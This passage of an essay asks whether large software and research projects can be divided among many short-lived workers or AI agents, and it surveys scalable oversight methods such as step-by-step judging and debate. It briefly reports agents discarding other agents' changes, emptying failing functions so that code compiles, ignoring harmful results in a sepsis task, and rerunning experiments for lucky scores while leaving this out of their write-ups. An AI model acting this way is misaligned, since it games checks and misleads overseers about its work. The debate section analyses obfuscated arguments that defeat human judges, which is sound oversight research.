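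This is one case, told by the manager who regretted the decision, and nobody knows how the ten architects would have done. Still, a group fifteen times as large took as long as the architects had said they would need, so the extra workers did not make up for the lack of a shared design.

There were ten architects, so the case doesn't show that the design has to fit in one head. But they wanted ten months, and Brooks's ideal programming team was built around a lead programmer with ten years of experience. Brooks would divide 200 people into 20 such teams, so that only the 20 leaders had to coordinate the design. Anderson (2000) calculated in a lecture that this reduces the number of pairs of people who have to coordinate from 19,900 to 190. The other people on each team save the leader a lot of work by testing programs, building tools and editing documents, but the leader still has to understand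 the design.

### How IBM agreed on an interface

The System/360 computers themselves are a better example of successful splitting. Different groups at IBM built about nine models that followed the same architecture but had quite different internal designs. Each group could design its own circuits without knowing how the others designed theirs.

The architects needed a long time to make this possible, and they kept working on the interface while the others built the machines. According to Brooks, they met representatives of the builders for half a day every week, and the chief architect decided whatever the group could not agree on. Once a year, they held a session of about two weeks to settle roughly 200 remaining questions, most of them minor. The architects also logged every question the builders asked by telephone and sent the answers to everyone each week.

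Having several groups build machines to the same manual helped keep it stable. If only one machine is built to a manual and the two differ, managers usually change the manual, because that is cheaper. IBM couldn't easily change its manual once other groups had built machines that followed it.

Even a well-documented interface can leave out behavior that people rely on. When IBM's engineers made System/360 imitate an older computer, the 1401, they found 30 side effects of supposedly invalid instructions that customers' programs had come to depend on. The engineers had to treat all of them as part of the 1401's definition.

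Brooks and Parnas disagreed about how much of a project each programmer should see. Brooks wanted every OS/360 programmer to have all the project's documents. Within six months, each copy was about five feet thick, and there were about 150 new or changed pages to file each day. Parnas wanted programmers to see only the interfaces of other people's parts. Brooks called this a recipe for disaster if it depended on perfect interfaces, because programmers who can see more of the system can also find errors in the interfaces. In the 1995 edition of his book, he wrote that Parnas had been right about hiding information. But hiding information is safe only when someone has chosen the interfaces well and keeps correcting them.

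### When the solution is in another department

Steven Byrnes, who has worked on hardware teams, accepts that ten people can design a more complex device than any of them could alone. In his experience, though, they have to keep explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the same material, because every simplified description leaves out something that turns out to matter.

On a single project, he would often sketch algorithms, read the specifications for lasers and programmable chips, and work out what the users needed. He wasn't the best person on the team at any of these tasks. But sometimes the best solution to a laser problem is a different algorithm, and sometimes a problem with a chip goes away once somebody realises that the users need something slightly different.

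If a laser's signal is too noisy, a tree of workers might send a laser specialist the question "How can we make the laser less noisy?" She may recommend a much more expensive laser. Averaging several readings in software could be cheaper, but the question is only about the laser. A worker at the top could ask about software too, if she knew that averaging was an option and that the device had time to take several readings. Byrnes thinks people find such solutions when one person knows about all the parts involved.

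He concludes that 100 people with a tenth of the time each could not replace the ten. The project would collapse because nobody would understand it well enough to divide it sensibly or to know what their own part was for. He bases this on experience rather than an experiment. Copies of an AI model would all begin with the same knowledge of lasers and algorithms, but they would still have to pass on what they had learned about this particular device. Byrnes's teams worked as Brooks describes, with a few people communicating a lot, so their success is not evidence that short-lived workers could do the same.

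### Agents that rebuild existing programs

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using AI agents to translate Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on it at once, and after 11 days the new version passed every test. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices.

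Most of the work consisted of small tasks. One agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, yet they found errors that the compiler had missed. In one case, the new code freed memory that another component was still using.

The agents could work separately because Bun already had a design. Sumner decided to keep its structure and translate the code as literally as possible. He first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust. Agents then worked out which part of the program should free each piece of memory and recorded the answers in a shared table. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448.

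Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so their more than a million checks worked equally well on the old and new versions. Agents could learn from a failing test that something specific was still wrong, much like someone listening to the clicks of Simon's safe. They could also look at the old program to see what it did. Brooks describes engineers similarly settling questions about compatible computers by trying the existing machine.

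The agents still interfered with each other. About two minutes after they started on the full set of files, several began running commands that set aside or discarded changes in their shared folder, including other agents' work. Sumner banned those commands. Later, he asked the agents to get all the packages to compile, and some emptied the functions that caused errors instead of fixing them, so he had to change the reviewers' instructions.

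The old code was a single unit, but Sumner wanted to split the new version into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster. Two packages can't depend on each other, so agents first had to settle how the packages would fit together and decide where to put any code that would have created a circular dependency. Once they had moved that code, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which were small tasks that agents could sort by package and do in parallel.

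After the merge, users and developers found 19 new faults, all since fixed. One came from an agent that didn't have the right value for a limit on filenames. It put in 64 as a placeholder, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. No later worker acted on the comment, and all the tests passed. The placeholder cut the number of filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

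GitHub carried out a similar project more gradually. It moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that this took about 14.5 weeks and 128 sets of changes, with automated tests and human review. The old and new code could call each other, so GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. GitHub's own account, Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

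*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use with moving the Copilot runtime to Rust. But GitHub's agents had a working program to compare theirs with, so the project is better evidence about dividing up a known design than about finding a new one.

A translation can also be guided by a score for the whole program. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) used a language model to translate Codex CLI from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, then used public benchmarks for coding agents to guide repeated improvements. A benchmark score measures whether the parts work together, but a low score gives less guidance than a failing test because it doesn't show which part to fix.

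### Agents that start with an empty project

OpenAI describes a software product that its agents built, under the direction of three engineers, with no earlier human-written code. About 1,500 sets of changes went into the product, and after five months it had about a million lines, including internal tools and documentation. The agents also wrote the first version of the file that told them how to work on the project.

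This is stronger evidence that agents can create a large program than the translations were, because the agents had no finished version to copy. It is weaker evidence that short-lived workers can design one, because the same small team of engineers directed the project for months. The engineers had time to learn how the program's parts fitted together, and they could correct the agents when the parts didn't fit. Separating the agents' contribution from the engineers' would require a similar project in which no person or agent kept an overview.

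### When nobody looks after the whole

A team can have all the information it needs and still fail because nobody treats the overall result as their job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that used the same model. In one task, both had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and an untreated case was fatal.

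The instructions set two conflicting goals: the program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of those 28, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if nobody else were treated. To stay within $1,000, the program could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the cases. The agents had to choose which goal to give up, and the researchers measured how many cases the agents' programs caught.

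In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each part to a different programmer agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but about one point for Sonnet 4.6 and five for Opus 4.1. Stronger models didn't always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task.

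All the agents shared the same files and could run commands, so a programmer could have tested the assembled program. Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams were less likely to do so. When they did find a harmful result, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's responsibility. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that it accounts for a substantial part of the gap.

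They tried several ways of closing the gap on the sepsis task.

| Change to the team | Result |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | Helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 |
| Agents review each part, with or without instructions to consider safety | Did not reliably help |
| Every programmer is told to take responsibility for the safety of the whole | Did not reliably help |
| Programmers report safety concerns to the manager | Did not reliably help |
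| The manager first writes a document on the safety of the whole program | Helped a little, but not consistently |
| One programmer is responsible for the safety of the whole and may change any file | Worked with three models, less reliably with two |
| Both the document and the safety lead | Worked reliably |

The researchers also compared the teams with single agents that had extra instructions about safety, so simply mentioning safety doesn't explain these results. The safety lead had one clear duty and the authority to act on it. Brooks gave his chief architect a similar position, with the final say on anything that affected the whole design.

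Agents are often right to stay within their own tasks. Sumner had to stop his from running commands that affected each other's work. But factored cognition relies on self-contained subtasks, which may make harm easier to miss, because a worker who doesn't know the larger task can't notice that the answer to it will harm someone.

A safety lead might help there too, but the lead in this experiment had an easier job than it would in a large tree. The whole sepsis program was small enough for a single agent to build and test. In a tree with a million workers, no short-lived worker could read everything, so the lead's job would have to be split too.

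## Invention and research

Sumner's agents could divide the translation of Bun because the old program already had parts, and the volunteers on the Equational Theories Project had a list of 22 million exact questions. An inventor starts with neither and may know only the goal, for example a machine that flies. The useful way to divide the problem can depend on an idea nobody has had yet.

Suppose that in 1890 someone at the top of a tree of workers had to work out how to build a flying machine. She would sensibly have asked the others about the lift of different wings and the weight of engines. She would have been less likely to ask how a pilot should tilt the machine to one side, because many designers wanted an aircraft that stayed level by itself. That question makes more sense to someone who compares flying to riding a bicycle, where the rider keeps correcting a machine that would otherwise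 fall over. Once somebody has this idea, designing the controls becomes a separate task. Until then, extra workers would mostly produce more answers about wings and engines.

### Fire and the wheel

Yudkowsky's Hessian-free challenge concerned an idea that takes long to learn, but in the exchange MIRI published he also mentioned much simpler inventions. He understood Christiano to be starting with workers less clever than the average person. He wasn't sure that any number of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent fire or the wheel. About a quarter of people have an IQ below 90, so these workers are not unusually slow, but they lack time.

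Christiano wanted to settle the question by experiment, but he ruled out Hessian-free optimization itself as the test because developing new algorithms was "way, way beyond the scope of existing ML" in 2018.

Some researchers who study the history of technology think early inventions needed less insight than we imagine. They think bows and kayaks came from many small improvements over generations, as people kept what worked without knowing why. Others think these tools depended on an unusual human ability to reason about causes. If the first group is right, a long line of short-lived workers might invent a lot.

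### A wheel that gets faster

Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes an experiment on this question that Maxime Derex and colleagues published in 2019. Students in France tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 possible arrangements.

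There were 14 chains of five students, and each student had five attempts. Each student after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds before starting. On their last attempt, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour and the fifth students averaged 145.7. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154.

After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students in the chains got 4.60 right on average, and the fifth got 4.47. The wheels had improved a lot, but the test showed no improvement in understanding.

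The wheel's speed depends on two things. The wheel is easier to spin when its weights are close to the hub, but it gets a better start if the weights at the top and on the right are further out. In another 14 chains, each student could also pass on a theory of up to 340 characters. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about keeping the weights close to the hub, 17 received one about the better start, only six received one that covered both, and 18 received one that covered neither.

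The theories changed what people tried. Students who read that the weights should be near the hub mostly built compact, balanced wheels, then did better on questions about that effect and worse on questions about the other. Derex told Scientific American that people "get stuck with a partially correct solution". With only two effects, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. In a problem with ten effects, a confident note about one could lead the next worker to overlook the other nine.

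Later experiments cast doubt on the claim that the students learned nothing. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account by one of the researchers who repeated the experiment in Lyon, points out a problem with the original test. One of the three possible answers, that there was no difference between two wheels, was always wrong, so a student who spread her guesses evenly would lose a third of her marks by choosing it. The Lyon researchers removed this option, wrote longer tests, and found that understanding rose along with speed.

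*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third run of the experiment, with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels got faster again, and the written theories improved from the first person in a chain to the fourth. Scores on the pairs of wheels were not related to wheel speed or to the quality of the theories. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test measured a different skill from the one people had practised, because they had built wheels but were tested on comparing them.

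People therefore probably did come to understand something, but far less than the full reason the wheel sped up. Zwirner and Thornton (2015) found a similar result in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, when they asked chains of people to make baskets that could carry as much rice as possible. Chains whose members could only examine earlier baskets improved as much as chains that received teaching, although the taught chains made sturdier baskets.

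These experiments suggest that short-lived workers can make more than Yudkowsky feared, but they support his worry about how much those workers understand. Ought wanted people to endorse the reasoning behind each result, but a student who copies the faster of two wheels has endorsed only the observation that it was faster.

### When small improvements are enough

Somebody else had built the students' wheel, fitted the weights and decided that speed was the goal. Högberg and colleagues themselves object that an experiment can't test invention if it leaves no room for it.

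The students were tuning a design, and several features of the task made that easy. A run took less than half a minute and ended with an exact score. Moving a weight a little usually changed the speed a little, so a fairly good wheel was a useful step towards a better one. Four numbers describe an arrangement completely, so the hand-over note left nothing out. In Relay, by contrast, players might inherit ten pages of notes, and they found out whether their answer was right only at the end.

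The students also brought about twenty years of experience handling objects that roll and fall, although each worked on this task only briefly. Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that learners "do not tinker at random". The students tended to avoid arrangements that would obviously slow the wheel.

Lighting a fire by rubbing sticks together is harder to invent in small steps. Somebody who improves her technique a little gets warmer wood and perhaps some smoke, but still no fire. If people keep only the methods that produce a fire, they won't keep hers. A group might get there another way, such as by first learning to look after fires started by lightning, where any trick that keeps the flames going longer is useful at once. But if nobody finds such a route, somebody has to get the whole method right at once, as with opening Simon's safe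 when the dials don't click.

Slow feedback is also a problem. In Christiano and colleagues' example, a transit system takes ten years to produce one result, long after a short-lived worker has stopped. Some work may have no score at all, or only a misleading one.

Chance can also mislead workers who keep whatever scores best. Suppose a worker tests the same design ten times, and the scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten will, on average, be about 1.5 points above the design's true score. If she passes on only that result, the next worker may mistake the extra points for a real improvement.

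### Ironmasters and the Wright brothers

Industry has sometimes worked much like the chains of students. The economic historian Robert Allen studied the blast furnaces of Cleveland, an iron-making district in north-east England. Between the 1850s and the 1870s, firms there raised the height of new furnaces from about 50 feet to 80 feet or more, and the temperature of the air they blew in from about 600°F to 1,400°F. Both changes reduced the fuel needed per ton of iron.

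A firm building a new furnace might make it slightly taller than existing ones. Its engineers then told others how the furnace performed, in conversation and in papers for engineering societies. If the taller furnace used less fuel, the next firm could build one a little taller still. Allen called this process, which no single firm planned, collective invention.

The ironmasters had a measurable goal and could approach it in steps that each brought a benefit. But each firm built a whole furnace, under engineers with years of experience, and shared the results, so the problem was not divided into small pieces. The firms were also improving an existing design. The case shows that many people can make a large advance without one of them directing it, but it provides little evidence about workers who each see only a fragment of the problem.

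The parts of the Wright brothers' problem were much harder to develop separately. In a 1901 lecture, Wilbur Wright divided the difficulties of flight into three kinds: building the wings, producing and applying the power, and balancing and steering the machine in the air. He and his brother Orville thought the third was the least developed and put much of their effort into it. The split was a good one, but the same two people then worked on every part.

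What the Wright brothers learned about one part of their aircraft kept changing what they needed from another. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published figures, so they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wings. The glider they built from those results had a new problem. The pilot twisted the wings to level the machine, but this also changed the drag on each side, and the fixed fins at the back could make the glider swing round and slide into the ground. Orville suggested making the tail movable, and Wilbur suggested connecting it to the control that twisted the wings, so that the pilot would always move both together.

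A worker assigned only the tail of the Wright brothers' glider might have spent her time improving its fixed fins. Realizing that the tail should move with the wings required knowing how the pilot twisted the wings and what went wrong when he did. The brothers later designed their propellers by treating each blade as a wing moving in a circle, which let them reuse their wind tunnel findings.

This doesn't prove that one or two people had to keep the whole problem in mind. The Wrights read the work of earlier experimenters and exchanged many letters with the engineer Octave Chanute, and other people might have solved the same problems a few years later. The Wrights also worked for four years before their first powered flight in 1903. A larger group might have coordinated the designs of the wings and tail by talking constantly, as Byrnes's hardware teams did. A tree of isolated workers would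 have had more trouble, because no one in it would have had a reason to send findings about the wings to the person working on the tail.

### Soares on researchers who don't stack

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks AI alignment research is hard to divide among people. He says alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". They would stack if a team four times as large could finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new person with the skill and drive to lead research sets off in a new direction. He sees no synergy between Yudkowsky's work and Christiano's, and thinks that adding Wentworth doesn't really speed up either of them.

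Soares argues that there are very many directions to explore and that most people can't make progress without an intuition to guide them. People with a promising intuition are rare, so two of them are unlikely to have the same one. Assistants and operations staff can help such a person, perhaps doubling her speed. He has tried several ways of getting leading researchers to work in the same direction and failed, though he grants that someone else might succeed.

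He gives a deliberately crude model in which every leader's approach would eventually work, but only after 30 years of study. Adding leaders then saves no time. He acknowledges that real paths differ in length, so more people help at least a little. This could matter quite a lot. Suppose each path takes between 10 and 50 years, every length is equally likely, and nobody can tell in advance which paths are short. With n people on separate paths, the first success takes on average

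10 + 40/(n + 1) years

The wait is 30 years for one person, 20 for three and 15 for seven. Seven people halve the wait, but each makes a complete attempt, and the one who succeeds still has to understand her own path from beginning to end.

Readers who replied to Soares mostly extended his argument. One thought that demanding new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature, because young researchers at first add details to the founders' ideas and only a later generation seriously criticises those ideas. He couldn't think of any group that had sped this up. Another compared alignment to quantum physics, where he found younger researchers more willing than their professors to ask what the theory means. A third asked whether anyone had estimated how much of the work has to happen in sequence, but nobody offered an estimate.

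Soares's evidence is his own impression of a small field in which nobody has yet solved the central problem, so it is hard to say which of the directions were necessary. It also concerns people who disagree, whereas copies of one AI model would start with the same intuitions, and their work might combine much better. Soares himself suspects that Napoleon could easily have won his wars if he could have been everywhere at once. But the copies would also tend to miss the same things, which is a disadvantage when nobody knows which direction is right.

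### AI agents that try to invent a method

In 2018, Christiano considered this kind of experiment far out of reach, but it became possible in 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a new way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen this method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

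On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training considerably slower, and after adjusting for this the figure was 15%. Sol seems to have achieved this gain by copying older methods it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out entirely. Keeping whatever scored best had helped the students with the wheel, but here it raised the score without improving the method.

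Newer models probably knew the human method from their training data, so the researchers could see whether the idea was all that earlier models had lacked. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. In research, then, having the idea isn't always enough, because someone also has to recognise whether a bad result is due to the idea or to how they tried it.

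Agents do much better when they can tune something that already works. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had them reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The starting procedure took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled ones researchers had already published. Agents get quick, exact feedback from a step count, as the students did from the wheel.

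### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed that kind of score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The agent could start other agents and run its own experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

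The agents did all the research engineering themselves. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both papers still failed clearly, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6.

The reviewers thought that the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. The agents ran into trouble when these hypotheses failed. One agent was asked to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model is meant to handle. It tried several signals inside the model, found that they didn't work on its limited tests, and wrote a paper arguing that there was no useful signal inside the model. One reviewer called this "proof by example". The other agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring different approaches and settled on one after five hours.

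This is similar to the difficulty at the start of invention. The agents could divide their question into experiments and run them, but they didn't find a different question when the results were disappointing. After bad reviews from other AI systems, they added caveats and made smaller claims. Both agents stopped with more than half of their money unspent.

Splitting might even have helped here, because the agents could start copies of themselves that knew nothing about the failed approaches and could have looked at the problem afresh. They routinely used such copies for other jobs, but rarely to start the problem over.

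Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that coordinates several agents. The agents failed in much the same way, though they spent the $3,000 in just over two days. They ran most of their experiments on many small ideas and had little money left when they chose one to test properly.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Stronger models have also appeared since. The results are good evidence that mid-2026 agents lacked some of the judgment research needs. They are much weaker evidence about splitting, because the agent with the overview failed too. If neither a single agent nor a group can do a task, nobody can tell how much dividing the work worsened the result.

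### Research tasks that people have already chosen

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes AI companies in general in similar terms, but adds that in some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas.

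EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's November 2026 estimates of how often its agents finish such tasks without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

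These figures show agents becoming much better at pieces of research that somebody has already separated from the rest. They don't show that agents could have chosen the pieces, or that shorter pieces would be better. If a six-hour task were two three-hour tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, agents would finish both 21% of the time. The actual rate for longer tasks was 35%. The longer tasks may have been easier in other ways, so the higher rate isn't evidence against splitting, but it gives no reason to cut every task in two.

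The same caution applies to the overall pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Such a speed-up could come from agents that each work on a long task, from many agents with small tasks, or from researchers who use both.

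### What would count as evidence about splitting

A smaller finding from the Kirgis experiments comes closer to testing whether a research agent can hand its work on. A software fault kept crashing the agent's session, and each time it restarted, the agent lost the context it had built up and had to continue from its project files and a short summary of the error. This happened 14 times in one run and five times in the other, yet the researchers saw no difference in the quality of the papers. The files may have preserved what mattered, but since both papers were poor, it is equally possible that there was little to lose.

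The other finding comes from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which reports little evidence that models get better at a complicated board game by playing it repeatedly. Kirgis and colleagues mention a version of this test in which models could write down what they had learned but still hadn't improved after 30 games. The students with the wheel improved within 25 attempts while passing on only two arrangements at a time. But a board game has far more than the wheel's four settings, and a player has to work out which of her many decisions affected the result before she can write anything useful.

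A better experiment would start with a discovery that one agent can make while keeping the full record of its work. Researchers could then give the same total computing time to copies that each stop after a few minutes and leave only notes, and compare how often each arrangement succeeds. The 2026 research questions would be a poor test because agents failed at them even when given days. The mathematical problems that agents now solve would work better, provided the copies hadn't seen the answers in training.

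## Judging work by checking it in pieces

The reviewers who rejected the AI agents' two research papers could judge them because they had already studied the same questions. Someone who oversees an AI system often won't have this advantage. If the system writes a program that nobody on the staff can follow, someone still has to decide whether to use it. One option is to split the checking instead of the work, so that each judge looks at one piece she can understand without the rest.

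### One step of an argument at a time

Ought turned to this idea in 2019, when its trees of subtasks had grown too large. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes the resulting experiment. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. She then made the best short argument she could for the claim, even if it was false, using a few subclaims, each backed by quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that counted against each step of the argument.

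Each judge saw only one step of an argument, without the review. Some judges estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others decided whether the quotes supported one of the subclaims. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

Judges who saw a claim with no argument could not tell whether it was true. With arguments of about four steps and its best settings for combining the judgments, Ought accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. That is 69% correct (34 of 49), compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data. With another reasonable setting, it accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Arguments with subclaims also did not clearly do better than arguments that went straight from quotes to the main claim.

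In eight of the nine cases where judges accepted a false claim, they failed to notice that some evidence was missing. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that he was excited because of its politics. He was actually excited by its artistic approach to history. The second expert could see this gap but couldn't point it out, because he or she could only reply with quotes and there is no quote to show that something is absent.

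Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called them "kids" and "brats", and a judge who saw only those words could reasonably take them for teenagers. Hints that they were older were scattered through the review's roughly 5,000 characters, but the reply had room for only 200 characters.

True claims often failed for a similar reason. One reviewer showed that he liked a film by describing its scenes over a whole paragraph, but no single sentence was convincing alone. The experts' mistakes also contributed to eight of the 12 failures.

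Ought expected larger arguments to help, because each step could be simpler. But its rule that every step must pass makes judges' mistakes matter more as arguments grow. If the judges wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time, a true claim passes 66% of the time with four steps and 1.5% with 40. Voting on each step would not correct a mistake that the judges share, and everyone who saw the word "kids" lacked the same context.

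### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI tried checking in pieces on much longer texts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although it could process only 2,048 tokens at once. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarise again, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. The model also received earlier summaries from the same level as context for the story so far.

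People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two. Reading a whole book took them more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks. The small tasks were quick because people compared each summary only with the text it directly summarised, which higher in the tree was a set of other summaries.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the model's summaries out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, and just over 15% scored five. On average, its summaries were much worse than those written by people. Scores for whole books were lower than scores for any of the separate steps.

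The summaries often read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he had been president. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance, but the model had too little context and wrote that he had proposed marriage. A rater one level up would have seen only the marriage proposal, so she could have approved a summary that repeated the mistake.

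Wu and colleagues doubted that better training would solve all of this. A growing resentment between two characters may be a main theme of a book, yet show only in details too small for any chapter summary. The researchers thought it might help to let raters look back at the original text when a summary was confusing. Later models can read a whole novel at once, without splitting it, but a person who wants to check a model's summary still needs 12 hours to read the book.

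### Two systems that argue

In debate, an opponent tells the judge where to look. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems argue about an answer, and each attacks the weakest part of the other's case until they disagree about something small enough for a person to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value. The change's author traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to a step that relies on a library. The author cites the library's manual. The critic replies that the manual describes a different version from the one in use, so the judge only has to find out which version is installed.

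If each exchange in a debate halves the part in dispute, ten exchanges narrow an argument of 1,024 steps to a single step. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes, who has run experiments on debate, used the example of planning a trip to contrast debate with Christiano's amplification. In debate, two models each propose a destination and criticise the other's proposal, whereas amplification hands parts of the planning to copies of a model.

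The first short debates about long reading passages didn't make judges more accurate, according to a review of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In later experiments, the debaters could read the passage but the judge couldn't. Quanta Magazine reports that AI judges in one of these experiments were right 76% of the time after debates between models trained to be persuasive, and 54% of the time without a debate. A judge can therefore learn something about a text she hasn't read from two opposing debaters who have, at least when the question is multiple-choice and a short quote can settle it.

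### One bad step in a thousand

All this assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters at first won by being evasive or by changing what their words meant halfway through. The researchers adjusted the rules to stop this, but they found no rule that stopped what they called obfuscated arguments.

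Their example from formal logic shows how to build one. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and that nobody in the debate can settle. She then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, claim 1 is wrong. If A is true, claim 2 is wrong, because F is false. So exactly one claim is wrong, but her opponent doesn't know which. She then defends each claim in the same way, using a new statement that nobody can settle. This gives four claims, one of them wrong, then eight, and 1,024 after ten rounds.

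Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. If she checks 100, she has a 10% chance, and to have a 95% chance she must check 950. These figures assume she never misjudges a step. If she is right about 99% of steps and checks them all, she will reject about ten sound steps along with the bad one, and she won't know which of the 11 or so is the real error.

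If the judge rejected every long argument in which nobody can rule out an error, she would reject sound arguments too. Suppose an honest debater gives an argument with 1,000 sound steps. Her opponent can say that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which would make it 63% likely that at least one is (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). This debate looks to the judge like one over a flawed argument, because in both cases one side trusts a long argument, the other doesn't, and every step she checks is probably fine.

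The honest debater can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. She divides the range where its smallest factor could lie into 1,000 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent can use a quick test to show that the number is not prime without finding its factors, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. But to say which, he would have to find roughly where a factor is, which may be far beyond what any computer can do.

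Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this trick, because searching for factors is known to be hard, but their physics debaters built arguments with no such warning sign. One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the whole argument looked suspicious. Barnes replied that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems, and that experience is hard to pass on in a debate. Another reader suggested that both sides write out their arguments in full beforehand. Barnes agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down.

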